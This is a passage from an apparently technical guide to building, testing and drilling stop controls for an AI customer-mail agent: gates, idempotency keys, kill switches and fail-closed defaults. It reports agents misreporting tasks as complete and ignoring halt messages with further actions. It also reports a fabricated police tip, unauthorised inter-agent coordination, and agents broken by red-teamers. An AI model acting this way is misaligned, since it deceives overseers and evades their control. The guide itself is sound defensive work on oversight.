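If the system checks for cancellation before acting on an approval, a late click on "approve" can't release an action from a cancelled run. A hold delays only the action concerned, so the agent can keep looking things up. A timer can reject the action automatically so that the hold doesn't last forever.

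When Khan sent the actions from the same 1,200 runs through SoundGate, none took effect during the pause or after the rejection. In a separate test on 20 τ-bench tasks, SoundGate released all 20 legitimate changes, adding about a millisecond to each. The sample is small, but it shows that the gate wasn't blocking everything.

Replacing the framework wouldn't have the same effect. Khan also tested Temporal, an engine that records every completed step of a workflow so that it can recover from a crash. Temporal didn't repeat actions when a workflow resumed, but a parallel action still ran while the workflow was paused for approval, and actions that had been cancelled or had timed out could still take effect.

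SoundGate works only if every action passes through it, and it can't recall an action it has released. If the harness crashes after SoundGate releases a letter but before the letter leaves, the rule against duplicates will block the next attempt, and the customer will get nothing until someone notices. When the risk is unwanted mail, a missing letter is usually better than a duplicate, but the company has to look for unsent letters after a crash.

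### One key for each intended action

Neither SoundGate nor the sending service can determine whether the fourth letter in the timeline arrived. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) shows that checking before a second attempt can fail.

Li tested nine models on simulated services for payments, mail, posts and similar actions, and made some requests fail without a clear answer about whether they had taken effect. When the action had taken effect and only the confirmation was lost, the stronger models almost always checked before retrying and produced duplicates in 0.5% of trials. When the request was still on its way, the same models produced duplicates in 56% of trials. They checked, found nothing and sent the request again, and then the original took effect as well.

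No method of checking can distinguish a slow request from a lost one until the slow one arrives. An agent that always resends lost requests has to stop waiting at some point, so it will also resend any request that is delayed longer than that. Waiting works only if the service guarantees a maximum delay. In Li's tests with a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking produced exactly one action in 99% of trials. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour did so in 84%.

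An idempotency key lets a restarted system retry an action without knowing whether the first attempt went through. The sender attaches the same key to every attempt at an action, and the receiving service carries out the action only once per key. The payment company Stripe saves the result of the first request with each key and returns it for every repeat. If the mail agent stops after paying a refund but before recording it, the next run can repeat the request under the key "refund for order 7731" and get the original confirmation without paying again. Stripe also repeats saved errors, so staff have to check the payment record before they try a failed refund under a new key.

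When Li allowed keys on every type of action that could be duplicated, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key after a slow request caused a duplicate. In two other cases the model made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "retry1" to the old one, and both retries caused duplicates. The harness should therefore create the key and prevent the model from changing it.

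*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) computes the key from the agent's name, the type of action, its content and the period in which it happens. This works when software repeats an identical request within the same period, but it is risky for letters. A model that writes the letter again will probably change a few words, which produces a new key. If the period is an hour, a letter first sent at 10:59 and retried at 11:00 also gets a new key. For the mail agent, a better key is the number of the customer's incoming letter plus the purpose of the reply, such as "reply to letter 48213" or "correction to letter 48213".

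The sending service should also keep one permanent record of used keys across all runs. SoundGate recognises duplicates only within one run, so it would release the same letter again if a restarted agent submitted it under a new run number.

If a mail provider doesn't accept keys, the company's record can prevent a second attempt but can't show whether the first one arrived. Checking before resending still helps, though Mansoor and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves a small chance of duplicates. The sending service should therefore pass a letter of unknown status to an employee instead of resending it automatically, as it did in the timeline. Li's results support this. When models had no way to check, they usually asked a person and so produced duplicates in 13% of trials, compared with about 30% when they could check but couldn't rely on the answer.

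### A queue that the company can recall

A letter in the company's own queue hasn't passed its commit point, so the company can still withdraw it. This requires a record of each letter's state, which the sending service updates in this order:

1. When a worker submits a letter, the service saves the text, the key and the run number, and marks the letter "queued".
2. Just before sending, it checks for a stop order and changes the mark to "sending" in one indivisible step.
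3. It hands the letter to the provider.
4. When the provider confirms, it changes the mark to "accepted" and saves the provider's number for the letter.

A stop changes every "queued" letter to "held". The service marks a letter "sending" before it contacts the provider, so a letter that went out can't still be marked "queued" after a crash. After a stop or a crash, any letter still marked "sending" without a confirmation may or may not have gone out.

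The company could also hold every letter for five minutes before sending it. At two letters a minute, a stop order could then cancel ten more letters. The delay helps only if the fault can be detected before the letters go out, for example by an employee reading them or a check for nearly identical texts. It doesn't help a circuit breaker that counts bounces, because the bounces would arrive five minutes later too.

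### A run number that shuts out old workers

A stop command doesn't always end a worker. The worker's machine may freeze, lose its connection and reconnect an hour later with a finished letter to send. If the company has restarted the agent by then, the sending service needs a way to tell old workers from new ones.

A run number lets the sending service distinguish the stopped workers' letters from those of the restarted agent. The stopped workers belong to run 41, and the company restarts the agent as run 42. When the stop order arrives, the sending service marks run 41 as invalid and refuses every later letter with that number, however late. The harness has to attach the number, because a model that could choose its own could use the new run's number.

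The same problem can affect the sending service. If the company starts a replacement while an old copy is only frozen, the old copy may resume and send letters directly to the provider. A provider that checked run numbers could refuse them. Otherwise the company has to cancel the old copy's key to the mail account before it starts the replacement.

| Repair | What it prevents | What the receiving service has to do |
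|---|---|---|
| Gate that remembers decisions | Actions during a pause, after a rejection or after a stop | Nothing |
| Key for each intended action | A second effect when the sender retries | Save each key with its first result, and return that result for repeats |
| Recallable queue | Letters written before the stop from leaving after it | Nothing |
| Run number | Late requests from old workers | Nothing if the company's gate checks the number, otherwise refuse old numbers |

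### Sorting out 16 letters

Now suppose the company has made all four repairs, and an employee stops the agent at 10:01:31 because it is falsely promising refunds. The stop holds the queue and ends run 41. The sending service's record lists 12 letters as held, three as accepted and one as "sending". The mail provider doesn't accept keys.

Staff should start from this record and the provider's rather than from the agent's account. In Li's main experiment, the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the trials where it had produced a duplicate.

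They should then try to find out whether the letter of unknown status was sent. If the provider has a searchable log, the sending service can put the key in each letter's technical header so that staff can search the log for it. Finding the letter settles the question, but failing to find it in the first few minutes proves little because the log may be behind. In this example the provider has no such log, so the status stays unknown.

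Next, an employee reads all 16 letters. Four promise a refund that the company doesn't offer. Two of these are in the queue, one was accepted by the provider, and one is the letter of unknown status. While the staff are working, a customer with a correct letter in the queue phones and gets her answer.

| Letters | What the company does | Letters sent after the restart |
|---|---|---|
| 9 correct, held | Releases them | 9 |
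| 1 correct, held, already answered by telephone | Deletes it | 0 |
| 2 with a false promise, held | Deletes the text and has staff write new replies under the same keys | 2 |
| 2 correct, accepted | Nothing | 0 |
| 1 with a false promise, accepted | Sends a correction | 1 |
| 1 with a false promise, status unknown | Never resends it, and sends a correction that makes sense either way | 1 |

Using the same key for a new reply prevents the old and new versions from both going out. The correction to the customer whose letter has an unknown status could read: "If you received a letter from us today promising a refund, it was a mistake. Here is the correct answer to your question." She can understand this whether or not the first letter arrived. If that letter had been correct and wanted, the employee could instead phone her or risk sending a duplicate, since a second copy of a helpful reply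 does little harm, unlike a second payment.

Corrections are external actions too, so they should go through the sending service under their own keys. That way, two employees can't both correct the same letter. Staff also have to check letters sent before these 16. If the fault began two days earlier, correcting the other 120 or so false promises at two a minute takes about an hour.

### Restarting without sending twice

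Once someone has found and fixed the cause, the company can restart the agent in this order:

1. Confirm that run 41 is invalid and that no old copy of the sending service still has a working key.
2. Load the permanent record of keys. Mark the keys of the three accepted letters and the unknown one as used, so that no worker can send those replies again.
3. Check each held letter again for opt-outs, closed cases and newer messages from the customer.
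4. Start the workers as run 42 with new conversations built from the case records. Joshi warns that a stop can leave a tool call without a result in the old conversation, and a model that resumes from there may make the call again.
5. Release the 13 letters at the normal ceiling, starting with an empty token bucket. They take six and a half minutes.
6. Compare the sending service's record with the provider's count of accepted letters, and investigate any difference before the agent writes anything new.

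If the stop followed a breakdown at an outside service, the workers shouldn't all contact that service again at the same moment. Stripe's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* recommends making each program wait longer after every failed attempt and adding a random amount to the wait, so that retries don't overload a recovering service. Stripe's own software does this and also puts an idempotency key on each request, which makes the retries safe. The mail agent can use the same waiting times when it reads case records. To send letters, it also needs the key record and the employee's decision, because its provider will deliver every copy it receives.

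## Testing the controls before launch and in live drills

The customer-mail agent's ceilings, deny-list, circuit breaker, kill switch and restart procedure so far exist only as a design. These controls rarely have to act, so a broken one can go unnoticed until the company needs it. A control can also do damage when it acts, as happened at Cloudflare, which relays traffic for other companies' websites and filters out attacks.

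On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare's engineers were enlarging a memory buffer so that the filter could catch attacks on a newly disclosed weakness in React, a tool for building websites. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger buffer, so they turned the tool off. According to Cloudflare (2025), they did this with a kill switch for filter rules, which they had used several times before, and they followed the written procedure.

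Most filter rules have an action such as "block" or "log". The rule behind the testing tool had the action "execute", which runs a further set of rules, and Cloudflare had never used the kill switch on a rule of that type. The switch correctly skipped the rule, but a years-old mistake in the next piece of code made it look for the skipped rule's results and fail when there were none. The order to skip the rule reached the whole network within about a minute. The affected customers' sites, which account for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic, returned errors for 25 minutes.

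In a later post, Cloudflare reports that most of its configuration changes now roll out gradually and are reversed automatically if something goes wrong. An order to stop an agent has to work everywhere at once, so the company running the agent has to find any mistakes in it beforehand. The earlier successes of Cloudflare's switch didn't show that it would work on a type of rule it had never disabled. The mail agent's kill switch has four scopes, from one case to all automatic messages, and a letter may be queued, held or on its way to the provider when the order arrives, so the company should test all 12 combinations.

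### From single limits to the whole system

Testing starts with unit tests, which check one part of a program on its own, because they take the least work and can't send anything. Each limit needs one test at the limit and another just past it, since programmers easily write "less than" when they mean "at most", as in the sample rule that refuses a refund of exactly $500. Testers should write down the expected result before running each test. Khan did this when testing agent frameworks, so each test had a yes-or-no answer that he couldn't reinterpret afterwards.

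| Limit | The gate must allow | The gate must hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Burst of 20 | The 20th letter at once | The 21st letter at once |
| Two a minute after the burst | A letter 30 seconds after the bucket empties | A letter after 29 seconds |
| 900 letters in 24 hours | The 900th | The 901st |
| Two letters for each incoming letter | The 2nd | The 3rd |
| Three letters a day to one customer | The 3rd | The 4th |
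| Five a day to people who haven't written for 30 days | The 5th | The 6th |
| No letters to people who have never written | Nothing | The 1st |
| Breaker trips at five bounces in 50 letters | The next letter after four bounces | The next letter after five |

These tests need a simulated clock because, at the permitted rate, the 900th letter goes out more than seven hours after the first. They should also cover mistakes that appear only when parts of the system interact. When two workers ask for the last permit at the same moment, exactly one should get it, every time the test runs. A fourth letter to one customer shouldn't use up a permit from the main bucket. An open breaker should stay open after a restart.

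Unit tests show whether a limit works as designed, but not whether it suits real mail. To find that out, the company can replay past mail through the gate with the controls set to record what they would have refused but block nothing. Three months of mail contains about 54,000 letters. An employee examines each one the gate would have refused and counts the false refusals, which are letters that should have gone out. The company might accept 54 of these, or one in a thousand letters.

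It might also accept up to two false trips of the breaker in three months. At the calculated rate of about three a year, the expected number in that period is less than one, and the chance of three or more is only about 4%.

The replay has to use the original sending times, or the token bucket will give meaningless results. It also needs the deny-list as it stood on each date. With today's list, the replay would wrongly refuse a letter sent in March to someone who opted out in May. Even a careful replay may miss some problems, because a live agent might try again after a refusal, and recorded mail doesn't include those new attempts.

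Next, the testers break parts of the system on purpose, still without real recipients.

| Injected fault | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|
| The sending service can't read its saved count of permits | No letter leaves, and staff get an alert within a minute |
| The sending service crashes ten times in 31 minutes | At most 82 letters leave |
| Four duplicate workers start | At most 82 letters leave in 31 minutes |
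| A worker from a stopped run reconnects | The gate refuses its letters |
| The opt-out database is down | The gate refuses every letter |
| The provider's confirmation gets lost | The letter goes to an employee, and the service doesn't resend it |
| The monitor stops working | All letters stop within two minutes |
| The monitor falls ten minutes behind | All letters stop within two minutes |

The last fault, a slow monitor, would defeat the current design. The monitor could keep sending its regular "running" signal while 20 + 2 × 10 = 40 letters went out unchecked. The signal should therefore include the time of the latest letter the monitor has checked, so that the service can detect the delay.

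The full run then uses the real model, harness and mail provider, but sends only to dummy mailboxes the company owns. The test account should be unable to send anywhere else. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, describes tests of Anthropic's models in which the models' actions reached real organisations. The models' instructions described an offline simulation, but the test machines had a live internet connection because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner.

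The obvious way to test the mail agent's controls is to rehearse the faulty database update. The testers copy the archive, replace every address with a dummy, make every fifth dummy undeliverable and run the update. With all the controls on, five apologies should go out and about four should arrive, and the gate's refusals should trip the breaker at about the 15th attempt.

That run did not test the breaker's bounce count, because faster controls acted first. When several controls cover the same fault, the fastest one hides any defects in the others. The testers should therefore repeat the run with the faster controls off. Without the limit on letters to former customers and the count of refusals, the bounce count should stop the agent after at most 27 letters. With both breaker signals off as well, an employee using the kill switch, with a stop time of 21 minutes, should limit the total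 to 62 letters.

Ordinary letters should run alongside the fault in every version, because a gate that blocks everything would otherwise pass.

People should also try to make the agent break its rules. IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* reports that testers at Scale AI, a company that tests agents before launch, got a professional-services firm's agents to break their rules 68% of the time in a multi-turn task. The mail agent's model may fail about as often, but the controls still pass if no forbidden letter reaches a mailbox.

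These tests should run the four workers and the agent that sorts incoming letters together. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* argues for testing agents as a team, citing the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board, which testing one agent at a time could not have revealed.

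### The must-be-refused probe

A must-be-refused probe is a forbidden action that testers submit on purpose to confirm that the gate refuses it and that it has no effect. For example, the company can put one of its own mailboxes on the opt-out list and have a worker submit a letter to it. Testers should check both that the gate's log contains a refusal naming the opt-out rule and that the mailbox stays empty, because either check alone can mislead.

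| Refusal in the gate's log | Letter in the mailbox | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The control works on this route |
| Yes | Yes | The gate logs refusals without enforcing them, or the letter also left by another route |
| No | No | Something else stopped the letter, or it got lost before the gate |
| No | Yes | The gate admitted the letter, or the letter bypassed the gate |

The third row may not be a success, even though no unwanted letter arrived. The mail provider's own suppression list might have blocked the letter, for example, and that protection would be lost if the company changed providers. Toyoda and colleagues record an action as "prevented" rather than "checked" if something other than the control under test blocks it.

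An empty mailbox is also poor evidence if the mailbox doesn't work. The testers should send a permitted message to a second dummy mailbox by the same route and confirm that it arrives. They should recheck the first mailbox a day later, in case a queue released the forbidden message late. The agent's report that it sent nothing doesn't count as evidence. TechRadar recommends relying on the receiving system's log, which the agent doesn't write.

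Fixed code should submit the probe, because a model might decline to write the letter, and then the gate would never receive it. The company needs a probe for every prohibition and for every route in its inventory, including scripts, sub-agents and scheduled jobs. A probe is also a good way to end any test that turned a control off, since it shows whether the control is back on.

### What formal checking leaves to testing

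A test covers one example at a time, while formal checking uses proof or exhaustive search to establish that a rule holds in every case a precise description allows. Formal checking is particularly good at finding rare sequences, such as an approval arriving at the same instant as a cancellation.

Khan built a mathematical model of the decision rules of SoundGate, his outside gate, and had a program search up to 75 million of the model's states for violations, such as an action that goes out after a cancellation. He also checked the rules with proof tools that don't have to visit each state.

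These results apply to the model, but the gate that handles real actions is a separate program. Khan gave both the same 12 million operations, and their answers never differed. He considers this evidence, but not proof, that the program follows the model. The guarantee also assumes that every action passes through the gate, which a proof about the gate can't establish.

The properties Khan checked only rule out unwanted events. He deliberately left out any guarantee that the gate eventually decides on each action it holds, so a gate that held every letter forever would satisfy all the properties. He also didn't check whether an approval really came from the operator, and a proof can't show that 900 letters a day is a sensible limit. The company has to settle these questions with the replay, the full run and ordinary security checks.

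Some programming languages do a little formal checking automatically. Cloudflare's newer software, written in Rust, didn't have the mistake that caused the outage, and Cloudflare says languages with strong type systems prevent such errors. Such a language makes the programmer handle a missing result before the program can run, even if nobody thinks to test the kill switch on an "execute" rule.

### Live drills and the stop time

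The last test before full launch is to stop the real agent while it handles real mail. The earlier tests used copies, which may have different keys or settings, and they didn't involve the people who would be on duty. At the average rate of 25 letters an hour, a 15-minute stop delays only about six replies.

In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky proposes a drill for network operators that also suits other agents. An employee gives an agent several harmless simulated changes, including a pending notification and a queued update, and withdraws its permission halfway through. Staff then check independently, without accepting a green light on a dashboard as evidence, whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials no longer work and any sub-tasks have ended.

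A drill for the mail agent can use dummy customers to trigger unwanted letters alongside the real mail. The agent passes if, after the reported stop, the dummy mailboxes receive only letters that were already on their way to the provider. After the restart, each real letter the stop held back must go out exactly once, unless staff have withdrawn it.

The US standards and security agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* on 16 October 2026. It sets out ten voluntary practices for "super intelligence" agents, its term for highly capable AI systems that act on their own. It recommends that organisations build ways to block, contain or terminate an agent's activity rapidly. Before deployment, people and AI systems should attack the controls to find weaknesses, but AI systems should do so only where an action outside the test's scope couldn't harm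 critical systems. Organisations should also run drills and simulations that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting. The one-sentence item on drills sets no frequency or pass mark, so operators have to choose their own.

The guide also covers testing after an incident. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, organisations should confirm that monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting an agent. They should also check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that the guide calls for shutdown policies for monitor outages and tampering, which a drill can test by disabling the monitor.

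The main audience is organisations that train or evaluate such agents with little human supervision, though NIST, NSA and CISA write that the practices may also apply to companies that deploy the agents. Their definition of a control incident can cover unauthorised messages and payments, but it excludes actions caused by prompt injection because they class those as instructed. A company whose agent reads letters from strangers should still include prompt injection in its drills.

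The drill should also measure how long the stop takes, counting from the first unwanted letter. Counting from the alert would leave out the time taken to detect the problem, which can be nearly all of the delay. TechRadar reports that a fabricated tip one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026 went undetected for 72 days.

Four records supply the times. The first dummy mailbox shows when the fault began, the alert system shows when staff received a warning and when someone read it, the gate's log shows when the stop order arrived, and all the dummy mailboxes together show when the last letter got out. Suppose three drills give these results, with a ceiling of two letters a minute and a burst of 20:

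| | Weekday, 11:00 | Sunday, 03:00 | Weekday, usual operator away |
|---|---|---|---|
| First unwanted letter to alert | 4 min | 4 min | 4 min |
| Alert to someone reading it | 2 min | 14 min | 6 min |
| Reading to stop order | 3 min | 5 min | 12 min |
| Stop order to last letter | 1 min | 1 min | 1 min |
| Stop time | 10 min | 24 min | 23 min |
| Most unwanted letters possible | 40 | 68 | 66 |
| The same, with a ten-minute timer from the alert | 40 | 48 | 48 |

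The company can tolerate 50 unwanted letters, so without the automatic timer it would exceed that limit at night and when the usual operator is away. Averaging the three drills would give 19 minutes and hide the fact that the daytime response is fast enough. The breakdown also suggests that the company needs a louder alert or a second person on call at night. The deputy who took 12 minutes to decide probably didn't know that he could stop the agent without asking. The drill can measure these delays only if it continues after the timer stops the letters, until a person orders the agent stopped.

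The stages of an incident response can take very different amounts of time. In Cloudflare's outage, the faulty change went out at 08:47, and automatic alerts led staff to declare an incident three minutes later. Finding and reversing the cause took another 21 minutes, and the reversal then took a minute to reach the whole network.

Staff also need to be able to reach the switch when other systems are down. Cloudflare protects its own tools with its own products, so a large outage could lock its engineers out of the tools they need to end it. Only a handful of people had emergency access, and they had few tools. Cloudflare has since built backup access for 18 important services. After exercises in small teams, it held a drill with more than 200 employees on 7 April 2026. The mail company should likewise run one drill with its normal login system turned off.

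Companies that haven't measured how long they take to stop an agent may overestimate how well they would respond. In a survey by WanAware, which sells monitoring software, about 90% of IT managers were confident they could find and remove a rogue agent, IT Brew reports. Only 26% expected to know within minutes how large its effects were.

A drill should also count the actions that take effect after the stop order. When Munirathinam relied on the models to obey a halt message, they took 195 further actions in 120 trials. A record of only whether each run eventually ended would not have shown these actions.

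### How many drills, and how often

A run of successful drills is weaker evidence than it seems. If a stop fails with probability p each time, independently of the other drills, the probability that n drills in a row succeed is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that n successes leave plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

After 30 drills without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 drills without a failure. If one of the 30 drills fails, the true rate could be as high as about 15%. If the company then repairs the fault, it has to start counting again, because the earlier drills tested a different system.

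Waking staff for 300 full drills of a mail agent is impractical, but a company can run the automatic part of the stop 300 times in a night against dummy mailboxes and save the full drills for the human part. The 300 runs have to differ in scope, load and timing. If they all stop the same kind of message under the same conditions, they are no better as evidence than Cloudflare's earlier uses of its kill switch. In Munirathinam's trials, the code stopped agents all 120 times, which puts an upper bound of about 2.5% on its failure rate, but only for agents whose actions pass through that code.

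The interval between tests matters because a control can break without any outward sign. Suppose hidden faults arise at an average rate of λ a year, the company tests every T years, and each test finds any fault, which staff repair at once. On average, a fault arises halfway between two tests and lasts T/2 years, so the control is broken about λT/2 of the time.

If a fault arises once every two years on average (λ = 0.5 per year), the control is broken about 6% of the time with quarterly tests, 2% with monthly tests and 0.5% with weekly tests.

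These figures assume that the test finds every fault. Suppose the weekly test finds only four faults in five, perhaps because it doesn't include triggering the stop from a phone, and a full drill once a year finds the rest. The control is then broken for 0.5 × (0.8 × 1/52 + 0.2 × 1) / 2 of the time, or about 5.4%. That is only slightly better than with a complete test every quarter, and almost all of it comes from faults the weekly test misses.

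The mail company could run the probes that its controls must refuse every hour, test the automatic stops every week and carry out a live stop every month. Once a quarter, the live stop should take place at night, with the usual operator away or the login system down. Staff shouldn't know the time in advance, because people respond faster to an alert they expect. One person outside the drill should know, so that they can call it off if a real fault begins partway through.

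## Keeping the controls working after launch

Drills reveal broken controls, but a control can also break between drills, while the customer-mail agent is running. If the sending service loses its count of permits, it still has to handle the letters that arrive before someone repairs it.

### Failing closed or failing open

A broken control can fail closed and refuse everything, or fail open and admit everything. The better choice depends on how much harm a missed message would do compared with an unwanted one.

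Suppose a late reply costs the company 50 cents in staff time and goodwill, an unwanted letter costs $5 to put right, and the gate breaks down for the busiest hour of the day. Failing closed delays 120 replies, which costs $60. Failing open costs nothing if the agent works properly, but if it has a fault, the four workers can send 18,000 unwanted letters, which cost $90,000. Failing closed is therefore cheaper if the chance of a fault in that hour is above one in 1,500 (60 / 90,000).

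Faults in the agent and breakdowns of the gate often have the same cause. At Citigroup, one missing data feed both hid the size of the trader's order and removed the amount from the warning about it. An attacker can also overload a gate on purpose if doing so switches it off. Failing open looks better when the two failures are unrelated. If the agent develops a fault once every two years, the chance that the two coincide is then only about one in 17,500.

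The company can set a default for each type of action, including two that the agent might gain later:

| Action | Default when the gate can't check it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading letters and case records | Open, for up to an hour | Reading changes nothing outside the company |
| Alerting an employee | Open | A blocked alert would hide the failure |
| Marking a case as closed | Closed | The change may trigger an automatic e-mail |
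| Replying to a new letter | Closed | A late reply does less harm than a flood, and staff can telephone urgent customers |
| Writing to someone who hasn't written for 30 days | Closed | Nobody is waiting for the letter |
| Paying a refund | Closed | The money may not come back |
| Posting in public | Closed | Readers can copy a post before the company deletes it |

Failing closed causes little disruption only if the gate rarely fails. A gate that is down 0.1% of the time delays about 219 of the agent's 219,000 letters a year. At 2%, it delays almost 4,400, and staff will start looking for a way around the gate.

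### Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025

A program called Service Control checks that each request to Google's cloud services is authorised and within its quota, a ceiling on use. In June 2025 Service Control crashed, causing an outage across much of Google Cloud. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from Google customer Ventrata, reposts Google's incident report, which gives the sequence of events.

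On 29 May Google added new quota checks to Service Control, installing the code one region at a time. The code contained a mistake, but no policy used the new checks yet, so every region appeared healthy. At about 10:45 California time on 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered the database, and the system copied it around the world within seconds. Service Control couldn't handle the blanks, so it crashed in every region, restarted and crashed again.

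Engineers identified the cause within ten minutes. The new code had an off switch, which Google calls a "red button", but they needed about 25 minutes from the start of the outage to get it ready and up to 40 minutes to roll it out everywhere. In some of the larger regions, the restarting copies of Service Control then all queried the same database at once and overloaded it. Regions took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. Google (2025) lists more than 70 affected cloud products, as well as Gmail and other office software.

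If an operator doesn't choose whether traffic stops or continues when a control fails, the outcome depends on whether traffic has to pass through the control. Google's Service Control blocked everything when a policy was faulty because requests had to pass through it, though nobody at Google had decided that it should. When a monitor that only watches traffic crashes, the traffic continues.

After the outage, Google decided to make Service Control fail open, so that it can still serve requests when one of its checks fails. This is sensible for quotas because almost all the requests it blocked were presumably legitimate, and a customer who exceeds a quota for an hour mainly uses capacity that Google can charge for or take back later. An agent's payments and posts can't be corrected later in the same way, because a check that runs after them can only report the damage.

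Google's off switch disabled a check to let traffic through, but the mail agent's kill switch has to stop traffic. A switch that turned off a faulty ceiling would count as an override and need the same approval as any other. If the kill switch took 40 minutes to spread, as Google's did, the agent could send 20 + 2 × 40 = 100 letters in that time.

Failing open can also cause trouble later. Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025), a copy of another Google report, describes how a network device lost its connection to its control system on 18 July 2025. The network failed open, and customers noticed nothing at first. Eleven minutes after engineers had found the cause, the network's layout changed. Because it was still failing open, the network sent traffic along poor routes, which overloaded some links and lost data. The table therefore sets a time limit on the agent's reading access.

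In *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, Hochstein (2025) points out that Google had staged its code by region but let policy data spread everywhere at once. Google now plans to spread such data gradually. Hochstein asks what new problems this might bring, and whether regions holding different data will cause a future outage.

Changes that restrict the mail agent should take effect faster than changes that loosen its limits. A stop order or an opt-out has to take effect within seconds, even if that carries some risk, while a higher ceiling can apply to just one type of letter for the first day. Before loading any new set of rules, the sending service should check it for blank or impossible values and keep the last valid set if it finds any.

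### Controls that fail together

On 12 June, Google posted its first public notice about an hour after the crashes began, because the outage had also taken down its status page. Some customers lost their own monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud. The outage also affected Google's services for access management, monitoring and logging. A company that relied on those services for its ceiling, monitor and kill switch could have lost all three when it needed them.

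Controls that share a dependency can all fail at once far more often than independent controls would. If three controls are each down 1% of the time and fail independently, all three are down together 0.01³ of the time, or about 32 seconds a year. If they also depend on the same database, and it is down 0.1% of the time, all three are down together for nearly nine hours a year.

A backup doesn't help if it fails in the same way as the original. On 20 October 2026 a cable fault cut the power supply to a Google data centre in the United Kingdom. Two controllers, one active and one on standby, should have started the generators. Google (2026) explains that both ran the same logic and used the same sensors. Engineers had disconnected a second power line for repairs, but the sensors measured voltage on the far side of the disconnected switch. Both controllers therefore treated the line as a working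 supply and left the generators off.

Staff then tried to transfer the load to another supply remotely, but the controller blocked them because of the same false reading. The batteries, designed to last about five minutes, ran out before staff could finish, and customers' service was disrupted for just over six hours. Similarly, if a kill switch sends its order through the software it is meant to stop, a fault in that software can block the order.

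AI models can also be a shared cause of failure. On 27 February 2026, Google changed the settings of a safety filter that serves all its Gemini models. The filter lost capacity, and many customers' requests returned errors over the next two hours. If the mail agent and its monitor both depended on Gemini, both might stop, which is safe but inconvenient. If only the monitor depended on it, the agent would keep writing unchecked letters until the sending service detected the missing signal. Using different models for the two still makes sense because the same hostile text is less likely to work on both.

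Independence for the mail agent requires separation in several places:

| What the controls might share | How to separate them |
|---|---|
| Database | The sending service keeps its permit count and stop orders on its own disk |
| Login system | The kill-switch page accepts a second login that doesn't depend on the company's usual one |
| Network or cloud provider | The kill-switch page runs with another provider, and letters stop if the sending service can't reach it for two minutes |
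| AI model | The monitor uses a different supplier's model |
| Code and settings | Staff change one control at a time and wait a day before changing the next |
| Staff | At least two people on duty can use the switch, and they receive alerts by different routes |

Under the two-minute rule, a network failure stops the letters even though no order to stop them can get through. OpenAI's Control Room fails closed for the same reason. The drawback is that an ordinary network fault then interrupts customer mail.

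No company can separate everything, but it can realistically aim to keep at least one control able to stop the letters after any single failure. Staff can test this by turning off each shared service in a copy of the system and recording which controls stop working. They will probably find dependencies missing from the design documents.

### Overrides

The mail agent's breaker will trip by chance about three times a year, so staff may start treating trips as a nuisance. Goldman Sachs's circuit breakers worked, but an employee then removed the blocks they had imposed.

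On 20 August 2013, Goldman sent about 16,000 mistaken options orders to the exchanges in less than an hour, before normal trading began. An option gives its holder the right to buy or sell shares at a set price. Goldman had just installed software to match its own options orders with customers' orders. According to the SEC (2015), a configuration error turned conditional orders into live ones and priced them all at $1.

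Goldman's circuit breakers shut off outgoing order messages when the message rate passed a certain level. In 2013, an employee lifted several of these blocks. *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (The Star, 2015) reports that he believed he had the authority to do so and that no one objected. About 1.5 million contracts traded within minutes of the market's opening.

The SEC found that Goldman hadn't properly distributed its policies on the breakers and that the responsible staff didn't fully understand them. Goldman also checked prices much more loosely before the opening than during the day, and its daytime limits would have caught thousands of the $1 orders. The bank paid $7 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings.

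Some overrides are legitimate, so the company needs a procedure for them:

1. Two people from a short list must agree, one asking and the other approving. Silence doesn't count as approval, and the agent must have no access to either person's account.
2. The request states the cause of the block and why the limit is wrong in this case. "The breaker keeps tripping" describes a symptom.
3. The override changes one limit to a stated value and has an expiry time, after which the gate restores the old value automatically.
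4. The gate records both names, the reason, the times and every letter that left under the override, in a log that neither person can edit.

Lowering a limit or stopping the agent should still take only one person. If nobody is available to approve an override, the limit stays in place.

For example, a product recall requires the company to write to 4,200 customers, which would take almost five days under the daily ceiling of 900 even if the agent sent nothing else. Two employees approve a temporary rate of ten recall letters a minute for eight hours and attach a list of the 4,200 customer numbers. The gate allows one recall letter to each customer on the list and applies the ordinary ceilings to everything else.

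The faster rate also raises the risk. With a burst of 20 and a stop time of 21 minutes, up to 20 + 10 × 21 = 230 recall letters could go out with a mistake in them. If an employee watches the mailing and can stop it within three minutes, at most 50 could go out, which is the number the company can tolerate.

### Drift

Controls can also weaken gradually, with no single decision that anyone would call an override.

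Temporary increases to a limit often become permanent. Citigroup's threshold for suspending trading in a stock stayed for over two years at the level set during the turmoil of March 2020. Small increases also add up. Suppose staff raise the mail agent's ceiling by a quarter after each complaint about slow replies. After five increases, it has gone from two letters a minute to about 6.1. With a stop time of 21 minutes, the largest number of unwanted letters rises from 62 to about 148. Customers have no reason to complain that a ceiling is too high.

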